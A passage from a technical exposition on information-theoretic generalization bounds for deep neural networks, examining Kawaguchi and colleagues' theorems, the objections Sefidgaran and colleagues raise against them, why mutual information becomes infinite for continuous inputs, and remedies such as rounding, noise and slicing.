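Dividing by $\varepsilon$ in the exponent makes the required number of examples very large. For 2 bits and a gap of 5 points, the formula requires more than $2^{240}$ examples. Better proofs could lower this number, but some distributions with many rare values require about $2^{(H-1)/\varepsilon}$ examples, which is about a million in this case.

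### An encoder that memorizes its training set

So far the encoder has been fixed in advance. In a deep network, training fits the encoder and the decoder to the same examples, and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that a small $I(X;Z)$ then gives no guarantee about the generalization gap.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and $2^{100}$ equally likely inputs, so a fresh input is practically never in the training set. The encoder stores the 50,000 training inputs with their labels. Its output $Z$ is the stored label for a training input and 0 for any other input, and the decoder returns $Z$ as the prediction. The training error is zero. On fresh inputs $Z$ is practically always 0, so $I(X;Z)$ is close to zero, and it cannot exceed 1 bit because $Z$ has only two values. The conjecture would limit the gap to less than 0.8 points, but the actual gap is 50 points because the network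 gives practically every new input the same label.

$I(X;Z)$ depends only on how the encoder treats fresh inputs, and this encoder treats them all alike. The size of its enormous table therefore has no effect on $I(X;Z)$, and a useful bound must also limit what the encoder has learned from $S$.

A 2018 theorem by Vera, Piantanida and Vega does allow a learned encoder, but Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that it requires $n$ to be much larger than the square of the number of possible inputs, and there are $2^{24{,}576}$ possible CIFAR-10 images.

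### Kawaguchi's two theorems

Kawaguchi and colleagues set out to repair the conjecture. They assume finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer. Theorem 1 covers an encoder fixed independently of $S$, such as one that someone trained on a public image collection and froze before training the last layers on $n$ new examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(W)-L_S(W)\;\le\;G_3\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z|Y)\ln 2+G_2}{n}}+\frac{G_1}{\sqrt n}.$$

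The information is in bits, and the paper describes $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ as constant in $n$ up to logarithmic factors.

This bound grows with the square root of the information, whereas the earlier one grows exponentially. Ignoring constants, with 20 bits of information and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, the earlier bound, $\sqrt{2^{20}/n}$, is 4.6, or 460 percentage points, while this one, $\sqrt{20/n}$, is 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

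The bound also replaces $I(X;Z)$ with $I(X;Z|Y)$, the superfluous information that $Z$ keeps about the image but that is unrelated to the label. Since $Z$ depends on the label only through the input, $I(X;Z|Y)=I(X;Z)-I(Y;Z)$. With ten equally common classes, $I(X;Z)$ cannot fall below 3.3 bits unless the representation loses information about the label, but $I(X;Z|Y)$ can fall to zero. The bottleneck objective equals $I(X;Z|Y)-(\beta-1)I(Y;Z)$, so for $\beta>1$ it rewards removing superfluous information.

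Theorem 2 covers an encoder that training fits to $S$. Let $\phi_l$ be the encoder up to layer $l$ and $Z_l$ its output. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(W)-L_S(W)\;\le\;\min_l\left\{G_3\sqrt{\frac{\big(I(X;Z_l|Y)+I(\phi_l;S)\big)\ln 2+\hat G_2}{n}}+\frac{\hat G_1}{\sqrt n}\right\}.$$

The new term $I(\phi_l;S)$ is the weight information restricted to the layers up to $l$. Its randomness comes from drawing new training sets and training again, whereas the randomness in $I(X;Z_l|Y)$ comes from drawing fresh inputs with the trained encoder held fixed.

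As $l$ increases, the encoder contains more trained weights, so $I(\phi_l;S)$ can only grow. The representation has passed through more processing, so $I(X;Z_l|Y)$ can only shrink if the layers are deterministic. Suppose an early layer retains 300 superfluous bits about each image and its encoder reveals 50 bits about the training set. For a middle layer the numbers are 60 and 100, and for a late layer 10 and 400. The middle layer has the smallest sum, 160 bits, which gives 4.7 points with 50,000 examples before the constants. (In the paper's experiments, the sum tracked the gap better than either term did alone.)

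At the input layer, the encoder is the identity map, which does not depend on the training data, and the superfluous information is all of $H(X|Y)$. At the output layer, the encoder is the entire network, so no decoder remains that could overfit. The term $I(X;Z|Y)$ therefore drops out, leaving a bound similar to Xu and Raginsky's. Choosing the best layer after seeing the data adds the logarithm of the number of layers under the square root.

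The memorizing encoder no longer causes a contradiction. It outputs 1 on about 25,000 of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs, and listing them takes about 2.2 million bits. That contributes about 550 per cent to the bound before the constants, so the bound is vacuous for this network, as it should be.

### Typical values and likely encoders

The proof of Theorem 1 treats each label $y$ separately. A value $z$ of the representation is typical if $\log_2 (1/P(z|y))$ exceeds its average, $H(Z|Y=y)$, by no more than some margin. Every typical value therefore has probability at least $2^{-(H(Z|Y=y)+\text{margin})}$. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so the number $T$ of typical values is at most $2^{H(Z|Y=y)+\text{margin}}$.

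To set the margin, Kawaguchi and colleagues describe an input as a function of its label and $m$ nuisance variables, such as pose and lighting. Suppose that changing any one of these variables changes the log-probability of the representation by at most $c$. If the variables are independent, McDiarmid's inequality limits how far the log-probability deviates from its average. With a margin of $c\sqrt{m\ln(\sqrt n/\gamma)/2}$, a new input has an atypical representation with probability at most $\gamma/\sqrt n$, where $\gamma$ is any positive number fixed in advance. Atypical values therefore contribute little to the gap, but $G_2$ depends on the margin, which is small only if there are few nuisance variables or each has little effect on the representation.

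On the typical values, the gap is a sum of $T$ terms. Each is the network's loss at one value times the difference between that value's true probability and its frequency in the training set. With probability at least $1-\delta'$, the training frequency of a value with probability $p$ falls short of $p$ by at most $\sqrt{2p\ln(1/\delta')/n}$. A union bound over all $T$ values adds only $\ln T$ under the root, which gives the linear dependence on the information. The older argument took a union over all $2^T$ labellings of the values, which put $T$ there instead.

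But there are still $T$ differences to add up. Their sum goes into the constant

$$G_3=\max_y\sum_{k=1}^{T}\ell_k\sqrt{2K\,p_k},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$th typical value given the label $y$, and $\ell_k$ is the loss there.

Theorem 2 adds a union bound over encoders. Training could return any of very many encoders, but most of the probability may lie on relatively few. The proof chooses a set of encoders that depends on the data distribution but not on $S$. This set contains the trained encoder with probability at least $1-\delta$ and has $2^{I(\phi_l;S)}$ members, up to a factor that goes into $\hat G_2$. Theorem 1 is then applied to each member with a share of the failure probability, and the logarithm of the number of members appears under the root as $I(\phi_l;S)\ln 2$. The total failure probability is at most $2\delta$, so replacing $\delta$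 with $\delta/2$ at the start reduces this bound to $\delta$.

### What the constants contain

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, raise three objections to Theorem 2. Readers can check each objection against the appendix where Kawaguchi and colleagues define their constants.

Sefidgaran and colleagues object that the information the encoder holds about $S$, $I(\phi_l;S)$, may grow with $n$. They take the advertised rate to be $\sqrt{(I(X;Z|Y)+1)/n}$, which would require $I(\phi_l;S)$ to stay bounded, and they see no reason why it should. The objection is partly mistaken, because Kawaguchi and colleagues give that rate only for a fixed encoder, and Theorem 2 includes $I(\phi_l;S)$ explicitly. But the concern about the size of this term is justified. If training is deterministic and any change to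 the training set alters at least the last digit of some encoder weight, then the weights identify $S$. In that case $I(\phi_l;S)$ is $n$ times the entropy of one example, so more data does not tighten the bound.

Another objection concerns two terms inside $\hat G_2$, namely $H(Z_l|X,Y)$ and $H(\phi_l|S)$. Adding them to the information terms gives

$$I(X;Z_l|Y)+H(Z_l|X,Y)=H(Z_l|Y),\qquad I(\phi_l;S)+H(\phi_l|S)=H(\phi_l).$$

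The bound thus depends on the entropies of the representation and the encoder instead of on mutual information. The algebra is correct, and the substitution does no harm for the representation. As the appendix notes, a deterministic encoder has $H(Z_l|X,Y)=0$, so the representation's mutual information equals its entropy. Most networks are deterministic in use, even if training involved random steps such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units.

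The objection still holds for the encoder. Kawaguchi and colleagues anticipate it and reply that one can model the same training run as random or, with a fixed random seed, as deterministic. Fixing the seed makes $H(\phi_l|S)$ zero, but then $I(\phi_l;S)$ equals the full entropy of the encoder. Noise during training can tighten Xu and Raginsky's bound by reducing the information the weights carry about the data, but in Theorem 2, $H(\phi_l|S)$ adds back whatever noise removes from $I(\phi_l;S)$. If we treat the seed as random, the bound includes the full entropy of even those initial weights that training never changes.

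A later theorem for regression, which means predicting continuous targets, uses entropy from the start. Zhang, Kawaguchi and Yao (2024), in *Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology*, bound the expected error by the training error plus a term that grows with $H(Z|Y)$. If inputs with the same target have representations close together, and the decoder's output changes only gradually with $Z$, then their predictions are also close. The theorem applies in the limit where the training targets densely cover all possible targets, and its extra term does not shrink with more data. It also assumes that the training representations are a fair sample of fresh ones, which is not true of an encoder that memorizes.

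The most damaging objection concerns $G_3$. Sefidgaran and colleagues suspect that it can grow in proportion to $T$, the number of typical values, and $T$ is exponential in the entropy. That is somewhat too pessimistic. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $G_3$ is at most $\sqrt{2KT}$ for an error rate. But $\sqrt T$ is enough to undo the improvement, because the leading term of the bound can then be as large as

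$$\sqrt{2KT}\,\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z|Y)\ln 2}{n}},\qquad T\approx 2^{H(Z|Y)},$$

and the exponential is back under the root.

For example, suppose a fixed encoder distinguishes $2^{20}$ equally likely values, and each value has a permanent label, 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. The decoder memorizes the labels of the values it has seen and answers 0 for the rest. After 50,000 examples it has seen under 5 per cent of the values, so the gap is about 48 percentage points, while the linear formula without constants gives 2. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because $G_3$ is about 1,400 here and the full bound exceeds 2,200 per cent. But the example shows that the linear formula without constants cannot hold as a bound for every distribution and decoder.

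Kawaguchi and colleagues give a condition under which $G_3$ stays moderate. If the typical values are sorted by $\ell_k^2p_k$, the squared loss weighted by probability, and the sorted list falls off at least as fast as $e^{-k/b}$, then $G_3$ is at most roughly proportional to $b$. This result is useful for networks whose errors concentrate on few representation values, but in the example above $b$ would have to be in the hundreds of thousands. The condition is also hard to check because it involves the losses at all typical values, including those that never occur in the training set. For a fixed finite problem, $G_3$ is asymptotically constant in $n$, but so is $2^{I(X;Z)}$.

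Theorem 2 correctly includes a term for the encoder, since the counterexample shows that some such term is necessary. The step from exponential to linear dependence is much less certain. It seems to require an extra condition on where the network makes its errors, and the 2 points are not a guarantee for a representation with 20 bits.

### Describing training and test representations together

Sefidgaran and colleagues replace mutual information with a description length. Their starting point is a game that Blum and Langford devised in 2003. Alice has a labelled training set of $n$ examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs. Bob has all $2n$ inputs without labels, in an order that does not reveal which ones are for training. Alice sends Bob a labelling of all $2n$ inputs that is correct on the training set. If her message takes $b$ bits in a code fixed in advance, then with probability at least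 $1-\delta$ the error rate on the test inputs is at most

$$\frac{b+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose a message leads to $k$ errors among the $2n$ inputs. Since the split into training and test inputs is random, the probability that all $k$ errors fall in the test half is at most $2^{-k}$. There are $2^b$ possible messages, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most $2^{b-k}$, which is below $\delta$ once $k$ exceeds $b+\log_2(1/\delta)$.

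Sefidgaran and colleagues use a simple classifier to show what such a description captures that mutual information does not. The classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 if it is above some threshold and 0 if it is below. With balanced classes, the mutual information between the input and the prediction is 1 bit, regardless of the number of examples. For $n=50{,}000$, Alice can describe all 100,000 predictions in 16.6 bits by giving the threshold's position in the sorted list of inputs. If the training error is zero, the test error is at most 0.04 per cent with probability 95 per cent.

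Their main theorem applies the idea to hidden layers. Let $Z^n$ be the representations of the training set and $\tilde Z^n$ those of a ghost set, $n$ fresh examples that training never used. For $K$ classes and any decoder,

$$E[L(W)-L_S(W)]\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{2\,E\big[D(P_{Z^n,\tilde Z^n}\|Q)\big]+K+2}{n}}.$$

Here $P_{Z^n,\tilde Z^n}$ is the distribution of the $2n$ representations given the inputs and the encoder. The prior $Q$ may depend on all the inputs, the labels and the encoder, but it must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the representations of two examples with the same label doesn't change the probability under $Q$. $Q$ therefore cannot be based on which examples the encoder was trained on.

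This bound is large for the memorizing encoder, as it should be. Among the roughly 50,000 examples with label 1, the 25,000 from the training set have the representation 1 and the 25,000 from the ghost set have 0. A symmetric prior assigns equal probability to each of the about $e^{34{,}650}$ ways of choosing 25,000 examples out of 50,000. The KL divergence is therefore at least 34,650 nats, and the bound is about 235 per cent. If all examples of a class share one representation, the divergence can be zero. For ten classes and 50,000 examples, the bound is then 3.1 percentage points.

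Between these extremes the bound can be very loose. Suppose a fixed encoder outputs the correct class and one more bit for whether the object faces left or right, with both directions equally common. There are only 20 cells, and the ordinary union bound over all $10^{20}$ decoders limits the gap to 2.2 points. But a symmetric prior has to allow for every arrangement of left and right within a class. This adds about $\ln 2$ nats to the divergence for each of the 100,000 examples, so the bound is about 330 per cent. More data does not improve the bound, because the divergence grows in proportion to $n$.

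In this case we can use a lossy version of the theorem, which takes the divergence for a coarser encoder and adds a term $\varepsilon$ that limits how much the original network's expected gap can exceed the coarser one's. If the decoder ignores the direction, we can merge left and right with $\varepsilon=0$ and return to 3.1 points. This also works for continuous representations that form a few tight clusters. Geiger and Koch observed in 2019 that this geometric clustering is more closely associated with good generalization than a small $I(X;Z)$ is.

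Merging doesn't help with errors on fresh data. A ten-class network with no training errors might mislabel 1 per cent of the ghost set, evenly across classes. A symmetric prior must allow these 500 errors to fall on any examples with the same label, in the training set as well as the ghost set, so the bound is at least 71 per cent whichever layer we use. A coarser encoder without these errors would lower the divergence, but $\varepsilon$ would then have to cover the gap we wanted to bound.

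Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove a version that holds with high probability. For any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, the gap is at most

$$\frac{D(P_{Z^n,\tilde Z^n}\|Q)+\frac{K+2}{2}+\ln\frac2\delta}{\lambda}+\frac{2\lambda}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, the ghost set and the randomness of training. To evaluate it, one needs the ghost set with its labels, and anyone who has $n$ fresh labelled examples can simply test the network on them.

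The theorem seems more useful as a guide to training. The variational information bottleneck, a common training method, adds Gaussian noise to the representation and penalizes its KL divergence from a single standard Gaussian used for every image. Since the theorem lets the prior depend on the labels, Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced this Gaussian with five per class. During training they moved their means and variances along with the representations, slowly enough to partly replace the missing ghost set. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional encoder and a linear decoder, this improved both test performance and the generalization gap by about 2.5 per cent, averaged over five runs. The experiment supports the new penalty, but the penalty could work even if the bound were vacuous for these networks.

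The follow-up *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) replaces the separate Gaussians with mixtures and uses them in a regularizer, which has a lossless and a lossy variant. It also extends the bounds to priors that don't satisfy the symmetry condition. This matters in practice because a prior fitted to the training examples alone will generally fit them better than the ghost set. The KL divergence between a Gaussian and a mixture has no exact formula, so the method approximates it.

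### Comparing the two distributions layer by layer

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024) also compares representations of training data with those of fresh data, but at each layer in turn. One bound uses the KL divergence between the two distributions. This divergence cannot increase from one layer to the next, by the data-processing inequality. The other bound uses the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and can be smallest at a middle layer.

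To find out how fast the KL divergence shrinks, they analyse layers that add randomness through dropout, randomly deleted connections or Gaussian noise. This is a sounder basis than the rank condition of Zhang, Liu and Tao, since such noise can blur any difference between two distributions. Still, a bound that falls from layer to layer within one network does not show that adding layers reduces the gap. The bounds from all the layers apply to the same network's gap, and a deeper network would have different weights and start from a different divergence.

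## Keeping the information finite with discrete inputs, rounding or noise

A bound that depends on $I(X;Z)$ is useful only if that quantity is finite. For a deterministic network with continuous inputs, it usually isn't.

Suppose the input is a single number $X$, uniform between 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs $Z=X/1000$. Multiplying the exact value of $Z$ by 1,000 recovers $X$, including its first $k$ binary digits. These digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so by the data-processing inequality $I(X;Z)\ge k$ bits. This holds for every $k$, so the mutual information is infinite. Shrinking the range of values doesn't make it finite, because an exact real number has unlimited digits whatever its size.

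Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that under two conditions the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights, meaning all except a set of volume zero. First, at least part of the input distribution must have a continuous density. Second, the theorem restricts the activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Sigmoid and tanh qualify because they are smooth and strictly increasing, and so does the leaky ReLU, which consists of two sloping lines. Under these conditions, even a layer with a single tanh unit has infinite mutual information with the input, although it reduces the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to one number.

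Since $I(Y;Z)$ is at most $H(Y)$, which is finite, the bottleneck objective $I(X;Z)-\beta I(Y;Z)$ is also infinite, and there is nothing to minimize. Some papers that train networks with this objective replace it with an approximation because they consider it hard to compute. Amjad and Geiger respond that it is easy to compute because its value is infinite. An estimator applied to a finite sample will still return a finite number, which depends more on the estimator and the sample than on the network.

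The ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, is an exception because it has a flat part. Amjad and Geiger describe a network with two ReLU units whose output is 0 up to $a$, rises linearly until $a+b$, and stays constant after that. If inputs fall only on the two flat parts, the output takes two values and carries at most 1 bit of information. But if even one input in a million falls on the slope, with a continuous density there, the information is infinite.

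Kawaguchi and colleagues state as a proposition that for a given ReLU network there are infinitely many continuous input distributions for which $I(X;Z|Y)$ is finite. This does not hold for every ReLU network. A layer that computes both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for each input number $x$ preserves the input exactly, so $I(X;Z|Y)$ is infinite for every continuous distribution. Even when such distributions exist, the proposition gives no reason to think that photographs follow one.

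### What storage on a computer guarantees

The usual remedy is to assume that the problem doesn't arise. Kawaguchi and colleagues assume finitely many possible inputs and finitely many possible encoders, which they call the natural setting for digital computers, since floating-point numbers have a fixed number of bits. They point to a similar restriction in the work of Xu and Raginsky, who consider countable sets of models. (Countability alone is not quite enough. A random whole number that takes the value $k\ge2$ with probability proportional to $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ has infinite entropy.)

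The finite-input assumption holds for any network that runs on a computer. It limits $I(X;Z)$ to the number of bits in an input and $I(S;W)$ to the number of bits in the weights. Kawaguchi and colleagues write that this makes the bounds nontrivial, but a finite bound can still be vacuous.

Assuming that the weights have finite precision leads back to the union bound over all networks that a computer can store. A million weights of 16 bits each can hold up to 16 million bits, or 11.1 million nats. With 50,000 examples, the bound of Xu and Raginsky is then about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. A bound of 5 percentage points allows only 361 bits, about 44,000 times less than the storage limit. The true value of $I(S;W)$ may be far below that limit, but we can't tell from the precision of the weights alone.

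An 8-bit CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits. The conjectured bound with $2^{I(X;Z)}$ under the root is useless at that size. If the image has all 24,576 bits of entropy, even the linear formula of Kawaguchi and colleagues gives 58 percentage points without its constants, and without them it is not a guarantee.

These limits also depend on the file format. If someone stores each colour value with 16 bits instead of 8, the limit on $I(X;Z)$ doubles, although the extra digits are mostly sensor noise. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raises the limit on the error rate from 10.5 to 14.9, while the predictions would probably be much the same. (Conditional mutual information, which concerns one coin flip per training example, avoids this dependence and is always finite.)

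In the bottleneck bound of Vera, Piantanida and Vega, the number of possible inputs appears explicitly. As Kawaguchi and colleagues summarize it, the bound scales as

$$\frac{|\mathcal X|\ln n}{\sqrt n}+\frac{|\mathcal Z|}{\sqrt n},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Z|$ are the numbers of possible inputs and representations. The first term comes from dividing by the probability of the rarest input, which is at most $1/|\mathcal X|$. With 50,000 examples, this term is below 1 only if there are at most 20 possible inputs. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 inputs, and the term falls below 1 at roughly 400 million examples. By then each input has appeared about 400,000 times on average, so there is hardly anything left to generalize to. The theorem also concerns a simple decoder that counts labels for each value of $Z$, and not the trained layers of a deep network.

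### Every one-to-one encoder gets the same value

A deterministic encoder has $I(X;Z)=H(Z)$. If it also gives different inputs different representations, then $H(Z)=H(X)$, so on a finite input set

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)$$

for every one-to-one encoder. A randomly initialized network that keeps all inputs apart therefore has exactly the same mutual information as a well-trained one that does so.

This limits what any bound based on $I(X;Z)$ can achieve. If the encoder passes on the raw pixels and the decoder does the memorizing that the encoder did in the previous section's counterexample, the gap is again about 50 percentage points. A bound that covers all decoders and depends on the encoder only through $I(X;Z)$ must therefore be at least that large for the raw pixels, and hence for every other one-to-one encoder, including one that places the classes in well-separated clusters. The theorem of Kawaguchi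 and colleagues for trained encoders has a similar limitation. At a one-to-one layer, $I(X;Z|Y)$ is as large as it is at the input, and the theorem adds a term for what the encoder reveals about the training set, so apart from the constants, the bound is never smaller at such a layer than at the input layer.

Making $I(X;Z)$ finite also does not make it useful for training. Amjad and Geiger point out that it changes only when a change in the weights gives two inputs the same representation or separates two inputs that shared one. Between these events it is constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot optimize it. The same is true if one computes the information from a data set, treating each example as equally likely. With 50,000 distinct images, the value is $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits for any encoder that gives each image a different representation.

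Amjad and Geiger illustrate what the objective misses with small two-class problems. In one, class 0 inputs lie close to the horizontal axis between 0 and ½, and class 1 inputs lie close to the vertical axis between ½ and 1. One network has a single unit that adds the two coordinates, and another has a single unit that returns only the vertical one. Both have the same $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Y;Z)$, but only the second correctly classifies a slightly noisy class 1 input at (0, 0.4). The first network outputs the sum, 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5 that separates the classes. The second also outputs 0.4, but its threshold can be 0.25 because class 0 inputs have vertical coordinates near zero.

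Another example has four groups of inputs, two from each class. One network puts the two classes on opposite sides of ½, and another leaves them interleaved. The objective again has the same value for both networks, although a threshold at ½ classifies every input correctly for the first and does no better than guessing for the second.

One remedy they consider is to measure information only after the final decision $\hat Y$. With ten classes, $I(X;\hat Y)$ is at most 3.3 bits, and $I(Y;\hat Y)$ is now higher for the network that separates the classes. But the decision already compresses the input, so the term $I(X;\hat Y)$ adds little, and the two networks in the noisy example still get the same value. The remedy is even less useful for a generalization bound, because the memorizing network from the previous section also has a very small $I(X;\hat Y)$.

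### Rounding the hidden values

Another option is to keep the continuous network and compute the information for a rounded version of it. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a corollary that covers any such scheme. Divide the possible hidden values into finitely many bins, replace each value with a representative of its bin, and let $C$ be the most that this can change the loss on any input. The original network then satisfies

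$$L(W)-L_S(W)\;\le\;B+2C,$$

where $B$ is the bound from either of their theorems, calculated for the rounded network. The factor 2 arises because rounding can change the population loss and the training loss by up to $C$ each, in opposite directions.

This settles the old complaint that one can get almost any value of $I(X;Z)$ by choosing the bin size. Coarser bins lower the information but raise $C$. With a single bin, the information is zero, but $C$ can be as large as the loss itself.

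To bound $C$, Kawaguchi and colleagues assume that moving the hidden values by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$ for some constant $L$. If no value lies further than $r$ from its representative, $C$ is at most $Lr$. They let $r$ shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the penalty falls at the same rate as the rest of the bound.

As the bins widen, the penalty grows in proportion to their width, but the limit on the information falls only logarithmically. For a layer of 512 units with values between 0 and 1, and with $L=1$, a cubic grid needs about 450 bins per unit to keep the penalty $2C$ to 5 percentage points, which allows up to 4,500 bits. Bins ten times as wide raise the penalty to 50 points and still allow up to 2,800 bits. The actual information can be far lower if the hidden values form a few tight clusters, so rounding seems most useful for networks whose representations are already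 nearly discrete.

The corollary is also awkward to use for error rates. $C$ has to cover every input, and each prediction is either right or wrong, so $C$ is 1 if rounding makes even one right prediction wrong or one wrong prediction right, and 0 otherwise. When $C$ is 1, the penalty alone is 200 percentage points. One can instead bound a smooth loss that lies between 0 and 1 and is never smaller than the error, but such a loss also penalizes correct predictions close to a decision boundary.

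### Adding noise

Noise destroys fine detail in much the same way as rounding. Kawaguchi and colleagues add to the vector of $d$ hidden values a Gaussian noise vector with variance $\lambda^2/d$ in each coordinate, so that its typical length is about $\lambda$. They then bound the gap of the original, noiseless network by the bound for the noisy one plus

$$2\lambda L\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

The steps of their proof give twice this amount, but this does not affect the argument. The trade-off is similar to that for bins, since doubling the noise doubles the penalty and saves at most about one bit per unit.

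In this result the noise exists only in the calculation, but one can also run the network with noise, so that later layers receive the noisy values. Amjad and Geiger favour this for training because it makes mutual information sensitive to distances between hidden values. If two classes have nearly the same hidden values, noise makes them hard to tell apart and $I(Y;Z)$ falls, while classes that lie far apart are unaffected. In their example with four groups, a little noise is enough to give the network that separates the classes a better objective value. Several published methods for training with the information bottleneck add noise of this kind, include a decision rule, or replace the objective with a better-behaved one. Amjad and Geiger conclude that these methods succeed because of such changes and not because of the bottleneck principle itself. That seems plausible, because the unmodified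 objective is infinite or has no useful gradient.

A network that runs with noise must perform its task despite that noise. Kawaguchi's bound also has an entropy term for an encoder that is still random when the network is used, so noise may not reduce the total bound even when it reduces $I(X;Z|Y)$.

### Coarser weights and random slices

The same idea works for $I(S;W)$ under the name of lossy compression. Let $\hat W$ be a coarser version of the trained weights, and suppose its expected gap differs from that of $W$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Applying the bound of Xu and Raginsky to $\hat W$ gives

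$$E[L(W)-L_S(W)]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(S;\hat W)}{n}}+\varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and a classifier predicts 1 above a threshold $W$, which it sets equal to one of the 50,000 training inputs. The threshold contains every digit of that input, so $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Rounding the threshold to one of 1,000 evenly spaced values limits the information to at most $\ln 1000=6.9$ nats, which contributes 0.8 percentage points to the bound. The rounding moves the threshold past only a few dozen training inputs, so $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 points, and the total bound is about 1 point instead of infinity.

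This is easy with one weight. With a million weights, even one bit per weight can hold enough information to raise the bound to 260 per cent. A useful coarse version would have to contain far less than one bit of information per weight on average, and someone would have to find it and show that it behaves like the original.

Sliced mutual information, which Goldfeld and Greenewald proposed in 2021, projects each of the two variables onto its own random direction, computes the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over directions. If $X$ is a pair of independent standard Gaussian numbers and $Z=X$, the ordinary mutual information is infinite, but the sliced value is exactly 1 bit because two random projections of the same point are only partly correlated. Sliced mutual information is also much easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information, since each estimate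 involves only two scalar variables.

However, sliced mutual information cannot simply replace ordinary mutual information in a bound. If $X$ consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers and $Z=X$, the sliced value is only about 0.00016 nats, because two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. Yet $Z$ still contains the whole input, and a decoder can memorize the training set as before.

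One can instead get a valid bound by slicing the learner, as Nadjahi and co-workers did in 2024. Before seeing the data, one picks a random subspace of the weight space with, say, 100 dimensions, and restricts the weights to it during training. Training then chooses just 100 numbers, and the usual derivation applies with the subspace held fixed. If each number has 16 bits, the information is at most 1,109 nats and the bound is 10.5 percentage points, a hundredth of the bound for a million free weights. But the guarantee applies only to the restricted network, which may fit the training data much less well. One can enlarge the subspace until the network fits, but the bound grows with the square root of the dimension and becomes uninformative at about 9,000 dimensions.

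### Using the distances between machine numbers

The arguments so far use finiteness only to limit the number of possibilities. In *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure*, Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer (2024) also use where the possible values lie. They start by treating the grid of numbers that a computer can represent as a finite metric space, which is a finite set of points with distances between them.

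KL divergence does not depend on these distances. Suppose one distribution always returns 0 and another returns 0 or $j$ with equal probability. The KL divergence of the first from the second is $\ln 2$ whether $j$ is 1 or 1,000. Their Wasserstein distance is $j/2$, because half the probability has to move a distance $j$.

The argument of Kratsios and colleagues concerns models that are $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the output by at most $Lr$. If the loss is Lipschitz too, the gap of every such model is at most a constant $\bar L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the data distribution and the training sample. What remains is to bound that distance, and here they have a choice. One can place $k$ points in a space of any dimension $m$, but the distances between them may change. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, can go on a line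 at 0, 2 and 1, which keeps the longest distance but shrinks the other two by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Let $\tau_m$ be the ratio between the largest and the smallest stretching factor, and $D$ the greatest distance between two possible examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap of every model in the class is at most

$$\bar L D\left(c_m(2\tau_m-1)\,r_m(n)+\tau_m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right),$$

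where $c_m$ depends only on $m$. The rate $r_m(n)$ is $n^{-1/2}$ for $m=1$ and $n^{-1/m}$ for $m\ge3$. A small $m$ thus gives a fast rate but a large distortion, and one can use whichever $m$ gives the smallest bound for the available $n$.

For $m=1$ the distortion can be as large as $12k$, where $k$ is the number of possible input–label pairs. Even with $\bar L D=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound then falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds about $2{,}000k^2$, so the number of examples needed again grows with the square of the number of possible pairs. For 1,000 possible pairs, it is about 2 billion.

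If $m$ is the original dimension, there is no distortion and $k$ drops out, but the rate becomes very slow. A CIFAR-10 image has $m=3{,}072$ colour values, so $n^{-1/m}$ is 0.996 at $n=50{,}000$, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many examples.

Kratsios and colleagues compare their bound with the union bound for all two-class classifiers on a grid of $k$ points in $d$ dimensions, and describe theirs as more robust when the grid becomes finer. The leading terms are

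$$8\left(\frac kn\right)^{1/d}\quad\text{and}\quad 0.59\left(\frac kn\right)^{1/2}.$$

For $d\ge3$ the geometric bound is smaller only if $k$ is much larger than $n$, and then both bounds exceed 8. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so for them the improvement occurs only where both bounds are vacuous. The geometric approach has a clearer advantage for smooth functions of a few variables. With a fixed Lipschitz constant, the version with $m=d$ does not get worse as precision increases, whereas a union bound over all functions on the grid does.

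Kratsios and colleagues' corollary for ReLU networks assumes that at most $Cd^s$ different inputs actually occur, for some constants $C$ and $s$. It applies to a class of networks only six units wide that round only their inputs and outputs and compute with high precision in the layers in between. Up to an unspecified constant, the bound contains the factor $2^{p+1}M^2/\sqrt n$, where machine numbers have the form $a/2^j$ with $|a|\le M$ and $j\le p$. For 8-bit values with $M=255$ and $p=8$, this factor alone is about 150,000 at $n=50{,}000$. Kratsios and colleagues show that the bound has a better rate than an older type of bound in a setting where $d=\sqrt n$, but only for $s<1/2$. With $C=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, this condition would allow at most 55 different images.

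### Bounding the gap by the uncertainty about labels

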